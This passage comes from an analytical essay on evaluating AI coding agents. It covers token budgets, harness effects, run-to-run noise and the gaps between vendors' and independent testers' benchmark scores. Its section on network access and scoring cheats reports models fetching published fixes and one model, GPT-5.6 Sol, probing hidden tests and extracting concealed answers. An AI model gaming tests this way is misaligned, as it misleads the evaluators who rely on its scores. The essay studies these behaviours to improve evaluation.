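The slope g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million, g is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5. The curve counts as flat when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

That test is strict for a small benchmark. With 86 Terminal-Bench tasks and five attempts at each, 0.3 points is about one attempt, so two late successes are enough to make a curve count as rising. By this test, all six models' scores were still rising at 10 million tokens, but going from 7.3 million to 10 million added only 1.3 points on average. It makes sense to consider the likely size of the remaining gain as well as the slope.

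The apparent gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same experiments, says that Terminal-Bench scores keep improving at ten times the budget public evaluations typically report. That claim apparently starts from the low end of the published budgets for this benchmark, which range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. Measured from the high end, the remaining gain is small.

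A flat curve can be misleading, because a turn cap, a timeout or a full context window can stop attempts before the token budget does. Counting the reasons why attempts ended would reveal this. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a rule ended an attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, that rule ended 92% of attempts, and 8% ran out of tokens. The flat curve shows that the models stopped producing new answers in this harness, but a different harness might have got them to try something else.

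If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do in that harness, and the tester should extend the budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. A harness comparison at 2.5 million tokens would mostly have tested which harness needs the fewest tokens.

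Larger token budgets may raise scores less on software tasks, as METR's check of Claude Code with 32 million tokens suggests. AISI cautions that its result may not apply to all software engineering.

AISI and the security company Irregular propose choosing a budget by cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. This cost falls at first as the model solves tasks, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that fail. The lowest point is a sensible budget for someone who wants tasks solved cheaply. But the model may still solve a few very hard tasks beyond that point, so a tester measuring its maximum capability should set a larger budget.

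AISI deliberately keeps a low cap of 2.5 million tokens in its regular series because, without it, models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. The cap also affects the trend. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

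When comparing two harnesses, a tester should draw both curves on the same axes and normally extend both budgets. Extending only one budget is a fair way to check a finding of no difference, as METR did, but it can't show that the harness with the larger budget is better. Comparisons over time have a similar problem when the harness and budget change together. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified together, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models, so the new scores are comparable with one another, but the rise can't be attributed to the harness alone.

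### Network access and leaked fixes

Many benchmark tasks come from public projects, so the answer is often on the web. Liu and Han gave the DeepSeek and Qwen models network access in early runs, then searched the tool calls for lookups of the published fix. They found lookups in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). The models found the fix through GitHub searches, pull requests, or the corrected file, and in 310 of the 312 attempts they then edited a file. Claude models looked up the fix in 4 of 445 attempts.

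The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. If the lookups caused that whole difference, they raised these models' average by around 18 points (0.71 × 25). The true effect could be smaller, because the attempts with lookups may have involved easier tasks or better models. The advantage went almost entirely to some models, which could easily change a ranking. It could also differ between harnesses, if one offers a web search tool and another leaves the agent to work out a download command. Liu and Han discarded these pass rates and replaced an instruction in the prompt with a block on network access.

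Blocking network access isn't enough to prevent cheating if the test container still includes the project's later history, as it did for many Claw-SWE-Bench tasks. Epoch AI therefore removes that history as well.

Cutting network access can have a side effect that is mistaken for a harness effect. OpenCode can't download its search program offline. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by 9 points when the program was installed in advance and by 20 points when it wasn't. Neither gap is reliable on so few tasks, but the extra 11 points would not have reflected how well OpenCode works for a customer who is online.

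Some tasks also stop working offline. Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks because grading them needs a public web service. When they tried a newer version of Terminal-Bench, they could use only the 53 tasks whose reference solutions don't need the network. A package mirror on the local machine can keep some tasks usable by letting the agent install software. For a test of the shipped product, where customers have web access, private tasks with no published answer might be a better solution.

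### Three ways to score a cheat

Blocking the network doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the test. In June 2026, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's ReAct harness and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in that harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

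| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The estimates are far apart because METR has few long tasks, and those tasks largely determine the time horizon of a strong model. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of these long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

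A harness's prompts may affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring rule could determine which harness scores higher. In this invented example, each harness makes 100 attempts.

| | Honest successes | Cheats | Score if cheats fail | Score if discarded | Score if cheats succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A | 50 | 5 | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| Harness B | 45 | 20 | 45% | 56% | 65% |

Harness A scores higher than the other harness under METR's standard rule and lower under the other two. Counting cheats as successes is the hardest rule to defend, because it rewards the agent for finding faults in the test. Discarding them makes sense only if the agent would have done about as well on those attempts as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting them as failures seems the best default, though it can understate the agent's ability, because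 an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Where possible, the tester should repair the fault and rerun those tasks in both harnesses.

The tester should also decide before the runs what counts as cheating and state it in the task instructions, in the same words for every harness. Programmers routinely download published fixes, and an agent with web access has no reason to avoid doing so unless it is told not to. Epoch AI tells models not to modify a project's tests, partly because the grader uses the original ones and could reject a sound solution that changed them. If only one of two harnesses includes such an instruction, the comparison partly measures the instruction's effect.

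## Telling a harness effect from run-to-run noise

An agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time it runs, so two harnesses can get different scores even if neither is better. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten reruns of one model in one harness on SWE-bench Verified. A 4-point gap between two harnesses, measured once, could easily be noise. Published harness gaps range from less than 1 point to nearly 48.

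### Large gaps and small gaps

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It concluded that the harness affects overall performance more than any other choice. The essay gives no error margins for these gaps. The hosting company also affects an open model's score, so the 15-point gap for Kimi K2 Thinking would be more convincing if Epoch AI confirmed that both harnesses used the same host.

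The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites its results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, and 34% in HAL Generalist, the leaderboard's own general harness. Between the same two harnesses, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

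Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows a similar range for a newer model. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores range from 58.0% for Claude Code to 79.8% for ForgeCode. Terminus 2, from the benchmark's own team, scored 62.9%. The published error margins are between 1.6 and 2.9 points. If all nine harnesses were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2.5 points, the best and worst would typically differ by about 7 points, so chance can't account for a gap of nearly 22.

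Other studies found much less. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a benchmark of long software tasks and ran three open-weight models on it in three harnesses. Each model attempted all 642 tasks once in each harness. One harness, Pi, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing, as OpenCode does.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap in points |
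|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in outcomes among its sources. The task accounts for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The other 65.0% is variation from one attempt to another.

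These percentages make the harness look less important than it is. Each outcome is either solved or not solved, so most of the variation comes from task difficulty and luck. In points, the harness's 0.29% means a harness typically scores about 1.3 points from the overall average, and the model's 2.65% means about 3.9 points. The model therefore matters about three times as much as the harness, rather than nine times. Because each combination ran only once, part of the 65% may also come from harnesses that reliably help on particular tasks.

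Scores this high also leave little room for differences. On the 51 tasks the benchmark labels as hard, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of about 22 percentage points.

### Seven models, three harnesses and a set of reruns

Liu and Han designed their study to compare a change of harness with a plain rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five of them in all three.

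They split SWE-bench Verified into two sets. The hard set contains the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour, where a harness seemed most likely to matter. The large set contains the 447 other tasks that work offline, of which 445 could be graded. This table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
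|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 | 19 and 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21 and 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 |

(Infrastructure faults removed two tasks from the run that solved 19 and one from the run that solved 14.)

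Each of the three harnesses came first for two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first on the remaining one. Averaged over all seven, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.4 points and OpenCode by 1.5, but neither lead is distinguishable from zero.

Forty-five tasks are too few to show that two harnesses are nearly equal, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the large set. The next table gives the gap in points, first harness minus second, with its 90% interval. The figures for Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

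| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

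In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, which is good evidence against a gap larger than 5 points. The other four all compare OpenCode with another harness on one of the Qwen models. Between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the average gap over the four models is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, so Liu and Han put the average gap within 2 points. This bound applies only to the average, and the true gap for any one of these models could be 3 or 4 points.

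Liu and Han first set their limit for "nearly equal" at 10 points, then tightened it to 5 after the runs on the large set. Fixing the limit in advance would have been better, but changing it doesn't affect the intervals, and readers can apply whatever limit they need.

### The same number of changed outcomes

On the hard set, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a plain rerun. Switching models changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, switching harnesses changed 7–8% of outcomes, and a rerun changed 6–8%.

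Even if switching harnesses changes the same percentage of task outcomes as a rerun does, one harness could still be better, because the changes after a switch could all favour one side while those after a rerun cancel out. Liu and Han therefore checked whether the tasks that only one harness solved in the first run were solved only by that harness again in the second. In 12 cases, two harnesses disagreed in both runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of them and the other harness succeeded the second time in 7, which looks like chance. The test is weak, though, because the same check between two different models found the same model succeeding both times in only 10 of 15 cases, which isn't significant either.

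Pairs of attempts also edited similar source files, whether or not the harness changed. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the two sets of files on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after a change of harness and 0.74 after a change of model.

Two results show how a single run can misleadingly suggest a harness effect. HY4-Preview solved five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode in the first run, but in the second it solved 24 tasks in each of the three harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, the harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

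### Testing the tasks that disagree

When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, the tester should compare them task by task. If Harness A alone solved b tasks, Harness B alone solved c, and there were n tasks in total, then

gap = (b − c) / n

Tasks that both harnesses solved, or that both failed, don't affect the gap between their scores. If the harnesses are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to favour harness A as harness B. McNemar's test gives the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

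For example, if 13% of outcomes change between runs, two runs of the same 45 tasks disagree on about six. Suppose five of those favour Harness A and one favours Harness B. The gap is 4/45, or about 9 points, but six fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. If all six favoured Harness A, the probability would be 3%. With only five disagreements, the probability could not fall below 6%, so no result would be significant at the 5% level.

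Dan and colleagues applied this test to their results. Kimi K3 solved 6 tasks only in Pi and 17 only in OpenCode, and noise alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. But they made nine such comparisons, so one result like this is not surprising, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Kimi K3 also lost five attempts in Pi and two in OpenCode to a compatibility problem with Node, which could explain 3 of the 11 tasks separating the two harnesses. Inkling's result is much more convincing, with 18 tasks solved only in Pi and 66 only in OpenCode.

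A tester can estimate the noise in a comparison before running it. If a share f of outcomes changes between runs, and the changes go equally in both directions, then

95% margin = 1.96 × √(f / n)

With f at 13%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.13/45), or about 10.5 points, for the 45-task hard set and about 3.3 points for the 445-task large set. An observed gap smaller than the margin is compatible with no difference.

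This advantage depends on having results for each task. Leaderboards often publish only totals, and a reader with nothing else must treat the two runs as independent. For 45 tasks and a success rate of about 50%, the margin is about 21 points, twice as wide as it would be with per-task results.

### How many tasks and reruns a claim needs

A gap exactly as large as the margin would reach significance only about half the time. To detect a gap reliably, meaning in four out of five attempts, a tester needs roughly

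n × r = f × (2.8 / d)²

where d is the true gap written as a fraction and r is the number of runs in each harness. For a 5-point gap, this gives 0.13 × (2.8/0.05)², or about 410. This table uses the same 13% throughout.

| True gap | Tasks needed with one run per harness | Runs per harness with 45 tasks | Runs per harness with 445 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 points | 410 | 10 | 1 |
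| 3 points | 1,130 | 26 | 3 |
| 2 points | 2,550 | 57 | 6 |

These numbers are slightly too low, especially for small sets, because the formula is an approximation. By Liu and Han's exact calculation, one run per harness on the large set reliably detects a gap of 5.2 points. With one run on 45 tasks, no gap, however large, is reliably detectable, and a 13-point gap is detected only about half the time.

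More reruns and more tasks reduce random variation equally well, but only more tasks give better evidence of how a harness performs beyond the tasks already tested. Ten runs on 45 tasks give a precise result for those 45 tasks. If a harness happens to suit them, running them again won't reveal that it does worse on others. A tester with a fixed budget should usually do enough reruns to estimate f, then add tasks before doing more reruns.

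The value of f also varies. It was about 7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, which would nearly halve the numbers in the table. Scores that give partial credit can also be steadier. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models three times each on 100 investment banking tasks and graded each task against about 150 criteria. The models ranked in the same order every time, and the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2 points. It would be about 2.5 points on a pass-or-fail benchmark of 100 tasks with f at 13%.

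### When the harness did matter

The clearest harness effect in Liu and Han's study is OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the large set. Much of it probably arises because OpenCode ends an attempt when a response reaches the length cap, which caused 33 failures. If those attempts had succeeded at the 76% rate of OpenCode's other attempts, it would have solved about 25 more tasks and scored 5.6 points higher.

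Two follow-up experiments support this explanation only weakly:

- Liu and Han raised OpenCode's cap from about 32,000 tokens to 131,000 on the 73 tasks where some run had hit it. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which falls just short of significance.
- They also gave OpenCode the same prompt to continue that Claude Code uses, on 41 tasks that had failed through truncation or without any edit. The success rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. The prompt was rarely necessary the second time, though, and appeared in only 15% of attempts, so this was not much of a test.

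OpenCode had the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the hard set, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Nobody has identified the cause. The true lead is probably smaller, because this is the largest of 21 gaps on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

To show that a harness suits one model better than another, a tester has to compare two gaps, which takes more data than measuring one. If the noise in the two gaps is independent, the margin for their difference is √2 times as wide as for a single gap, or about 15 points for 45 tasks and 4.7 for 445. On the large set, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by 9.2 points with Qwen3.8-27B and trailed it by 1.8 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These gaps differ by 11 points, well over the 4.7-point margin. Liu and Han's test across the four models also makes chance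 an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). The effect of a harness therefore depends at least partly on the model, and a gap measured on one model is a poor guide to the gap on another.

### Why the studies disagree

Reruns show that noise can produce gaps of several points, so it is a well-supported explanation for small gaps between single runs. Reporting the largest of several gaps, as Epoch AI did with its "up to" figures, also tends to exaggerate the harness effect. But noise can't explain gaps of 20 points or more, or even Inkling's gap of 7.5 points.

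Epoch AI says that harnesses matter most for weaker models, but the evidence is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that the range between harnesses was more than twice as wide on their weaker model, and Inkling, the weakest model in Dan and colleagues' harness study, also fits the pattern. However, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved fewer tasks than Qwen3.8-27B on the large set but had smaller gaps between harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 22-point range on Terminal-Bench even though it was not a weak model. Very strong models also have less room for improvement on these benchmarks, which would shrink their gaps even if the harness mattered just as much. None of these studies isolates the effect of the model's strength from other factors.

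A poor adapter between harness and benchmark can cause a large score gap. OpenClaw's scores differed by more than 50 points between its two adapters. Whether a poor adapter affected the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is conjecture, but a general harness that often submits its work in an unusable form would produce gaps like those for GPT-5 and o4-mini. Counting the empty or unusable patches from each harness would test this.

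**Harnesses that lack basic features.** Zhang and colleagues compared three harnesses of their own, using three models and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and ran each combination twice. The minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls or compress old context. The full one did both, checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. Switching from the minimal harness to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each gained 8.5 points. With 13% of outcomes changing between runs, the margin for this design would be about 5 points, so the gains look real.

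The 50-step limit may have increased them, since Zhang and colleagues report that attempts in the minimal harness often ran out of steps after reaching a plausible fix. In Liu and Han's study, agents averaged between 55 and 141 steps on hard tasks with two of the models, and mini-SWE-agent kept up with Claude Code despite having only a shell. A harness can therefore be very simple without losing points if it handles errors sensibly and allows enough steps.

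In all nine of Zhang and colleagues' combinations, the two runs' scores differed by at most 1 point. With 13% of outcomes changing between runs, the scores would typically differ by 3 or 4 points, and the paper doesn't explain why they agree so closely.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. In their experiment, the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model did. But they chose three models for their nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and built three harnesses to differ widely, so a high ratio was likely from the start. They also count six cases in which two models changed places between harnesses. Each involves a lead of 2.5 points or less, which could easily be noise.

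**Lost memory.** Experiments on puzzle games support this explanation well, since GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower at maximum effort in the harness that dropped its history and reasoning. Lost memory seems to matter less for fixing bugs. Of the 11 hard tasks on which mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context window with Qwen3.8-27B, another harness solved only 3. Solving those 3 would have added 6.7 points to mini-SWE-agent's score. The same calculation gives a gain of 1.3 points on the large set.

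Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data analysis tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 2 points between harnesses. On the data analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other. They also ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, and it solved 19 in mini-SWE-agent and 20 in each of the other harnesses. So command-line tasks don't always produce large gaps, although this test was small, used a fairly weak model, and didn't include ForgeCode or the other harnesses near the top of the leaderboard.

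So the Terminal-Bench range for Claude Opus 4.6 has no tested explanation. The nine harnesses come from nine organisations, which may have set different levels of reasoning effort. Gorinova and colleagues point out that this setting can change results even when the model's name and the agent's code stay the same. Some builders may also have tuned their harnesses on the benchmark's public tasks. Or the best harnesses may be much better than Claude Code at this kind of work. That would not contradict Liu and Han's results or METR's failure to find a clear gain from vendors' products, because neither study included those harnesses. To find out, someone would have to run ForgeCode and Claude Code several times each, with the same model, effort and budget, on new tasks that neither company has seen.

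## Reconciling a vendor's SWE-bench score with an independent one

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.1, while Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page reports 68%. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports 80.0% and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page reports 74%. Vals AI, a company which runs its own tests, ran both models in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks and got results closer to Epoch AI's than to OpenAI's.

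The gap between vendors' scores and independent ones varies, and for GPT-5 it is only about one point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* gives 74.9%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page gives 74%.

| Model | OpenAI | Epoch AI (484 tasks) | Vals AI (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% on 477 tasks, later 72.8% on 500 | 74% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% on 500 tasks | 68% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 74% | 75.8% |

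### How much each difference can explain

The cheapest way to explain a gap between the two scores is to start with the causes that can be checked by arithmetic alone, then compare the settings that both sides have published, and rerun the benchmark last. The effect sizes below come from various models and benchmarks, so they show how large an effect can be, not how large it was in any particular pair of scores.

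| Difference | Measured or calculated size |
|---|---|
| Task subset | Up to 3.5 points for a model that scores 75% after the tester drops 23 of 500 tasks |
| Chance | About 3 points either way between two single runs |
| Reasoning effort | 11 points lost by a small Qwen model with reasoning off in mini-SWE-agent |
| Attempts and selection | 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro when any success in ten short attempts counted |
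| Budget | Almost nothing at Epoch AI's limits, 29 to 49 points under a very tight cap |
| Network and project history | 8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 from the history alone, perhaps 18 for models that often look up the fix |
| Harness and tools | From nothing to nearly 25 points |
| Prompt | Hard to separate from the harness |
| Benchmark version | A "significant" rise at Epoch AI in February 2026 |
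| Grader faults | Usually little, if both sides use the same tests |

The figure for chance assumes that 13% of outcomes change between runs, as in Liu and Han's reruns on hard tasks.

A faulty test affects both the vendor's score and the independent one, so it contributes to the gap only if one of the two evaluators has repaired or dropped the task, or if correct solutions fail on only one evaluator's machines. The prompt usually changes along with the harness. Epoch AI, for example, tells the model after every turn how many tokens it has left.

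Vendors often put the relevant settings in a footnote. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* states that every evaluation of that model used compaction and Extra High reasoning effort. OpenAI recommends medium effort for daily work, so a customer who follows that advice shouldn't expect the published score.

### What the missing tasks can explain

Testers often leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their machines. If a tester drops m of the 500 tasks, then

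score on the kept tasks − score on all 500 = (m / 500) × (K − D)

K is the success rate on the kept tasks, and D is the rate the model would have had on the dropped ones. The largest inflation occurs when the model would have failed every dropped task, and the largest loss when it would have solved them all. For a model that scores 75% on the kept tasks, the limits are:

| Tasks used | Example | Most the score can be too high | Most it can be too low |
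|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 484 | Epoch AI | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 489 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 500 | Later Anthropic releases, Vals AI | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI says that excluding the 16 tasks it leaves out could change a model's score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if the model solved every other task and none of the 16. It expects a much smaller effect in practice, because at least one run on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard solved 11 of those tasks. Excluding the problem tasks changes GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

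OpenAI's exclusion of 23 tasks probably mattered more. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means about 357 solved, and 72.8% on 500 means 364. If GPT-5 did equally well on the 477 tasks both times, it solved only 7 of the other 23 (30%), and dropping them raised the score by about 2 points. OpenAI had excluded those tasks because solutions didn't reliably pass on its infrastructure, so a low success rate isn't surprising.

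### Working through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

The missing tasks can explain very little of the gap for GPT-5.1. Epoch AI's 68% is about 329 solved tasks out of 484. If the model had solved all 16 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 69.0%, still 7.3 points below OpenAI's. If it had failed them all, the gap would be more than 10 points. Allowing 3 points for chance leaves at least 4 points unexplained. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 leaves about 2 points, so chance and the missing tasks could explain most of that gap, but only if both happened to widen it.

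Reasoning effort is the next thing to check. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1 at high effort, but the API default is "none", so a tester who leaves the setting blank gets a model that doesn't reason before it answers. Vals AI says it uses each provider's default configuration, except for the token limit. If it did so here, its 69.8% is the score for GPT-5.1 without reasoning. But Vals AI may have set the effort itself, since it labels some other entries "xhigh" or "Thinking". Epoch AI's summary page for GPT-5.1 gives only the score, not the effort setting.

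The harnesses also differed, though perhaps less than expected. OpenAI's had a patch tool that takes structured data (JSON), and Epoch AI's current harness also has a patch tool in OpenAI's style. Similar tools can still behave differently, and Epoch AI had found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. The harness could therefore account for all of the remaining gap between the two scores.

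To find the cause of the gap, a tester could look up the effort level and benchmark version in Epoch AI's logs, then rerun GPT-5.1 at high effort in Epoch AI's current harness. If the score rose to around 75%, the old settings would be the cause. If it stayed near 68%, the tester could then swap in OpenAI's prompt and patch tool, one at a time.

### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

Epoch AI also scored GPT-5.1 six points lower than GPT-5, whereas OpenAI scored it 3.5 points higher and Vals AI scored the two about the same. This may be because Epoch AI's two scores come from different versions of its test.

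Version 2.0.0, which raised scores by upgrading the harness, environments and token limits together, came out on 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI reran only "key models" on it. If GPT-5 was among them and GPT-5.1 wasn't, GPT-5 was tested with a better harness. This is a guess, but it would explain the reversed order of the two models and part of the gap between Epoch AI's scores and OpenAI's.

Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that Epoch AI's old set-up used tools from SWE-agent. Some models often failed to call these tools, which made the whole attempt fail. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with them, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% in a harness called Agentless. The failed tool calls suggest that much of this 25-point gap came from the independent test rather than from exaggeration by DeepSeek.

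An independent score from before Epoch AI's main upgrade measures a model in a fairly weak harness, so it is a poor check on a vendor's honesty. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves these scores out, but articles that quoted them still circulate. A day after the upgrade, Epoch AI also added Claude Code and Codex as harness options, so a current score can come from a vendor's harness. Vals AI has also changed its set-up. It previously used the SWE-agent team's larger harness, which has special tools for editing and searching files, and its scores from that period aren't comparable with scores from mini-SWE-agent.

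Independent testers can agree closely when their set-ups are reasonably good. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists the model at 77%, and Vals AI lists it at 76.4%.

### A gap between two independent testers in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, so tests of its later models can't be compared with scores from OpenAI. But two independent sources disagree widely on models from 2026, and their disagreement is unrelated to vendors.

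Vals AI ran mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, as did Liu and Han. Vals AI publishes success rates by difficulty, so readers can calculate how many were solved.

| Model | Solved of 45, Liu and Han | Solved of 45, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 18 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 20 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 40 |

Chance doesn't explain these gaps, because two runs on 45 tasks should usually differ by about five tasks or fewer, and these differ by 13 to 20. Different releases of the DeepSeek model might explain some of its gap, and Liu and Han ran the Qwen models on their own machines, which could have lowered the Qwen score a little. Neither explanation applies to all three rows.

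The most likely cause of the difference is access to the published fixes, which DeepSeek and Qwen models often looked up until Liu and Han blocked network access. Vals AI says it runs tasks in isolated cloud sandboxes, but this could mean only that the tasks are isolated from one another. Claude models rarely looked up fixes in Liu and Han's runs, and their scores fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 solved 41 of the hard tasks for Vals AI, and the newer Opus 5.5 solved 37 for Liu and Han.

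This remains a hypothesis until someone searches Vals AI's transcripts for downloads. Before then, it would be unwise to use Vals AI's scores for these three models as evidence of how well they fix bugs unaided.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, the data company Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models in two harnesses. CAIS, which tracks the progress of AI models, tested them in Terminus-2, which has only a command line, and then in Codex, to see whether it could reproduce OpenAI's figures.

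| Model, extra-high effort | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | OpenAI's score, as CAIS gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The middle column lets us separate the harness's contribution to each gap from everything else. For GPT-5.4, the harness accounts for 4.2 of the 7.2 points, and everything else accounts for 3.0. For the nano model, the harness accounts for 14.7 of 15.0 points. CAIS describes this as reproducing OpenAI's numbers, which is fair for nano but slightly overstates the match for the other two models.

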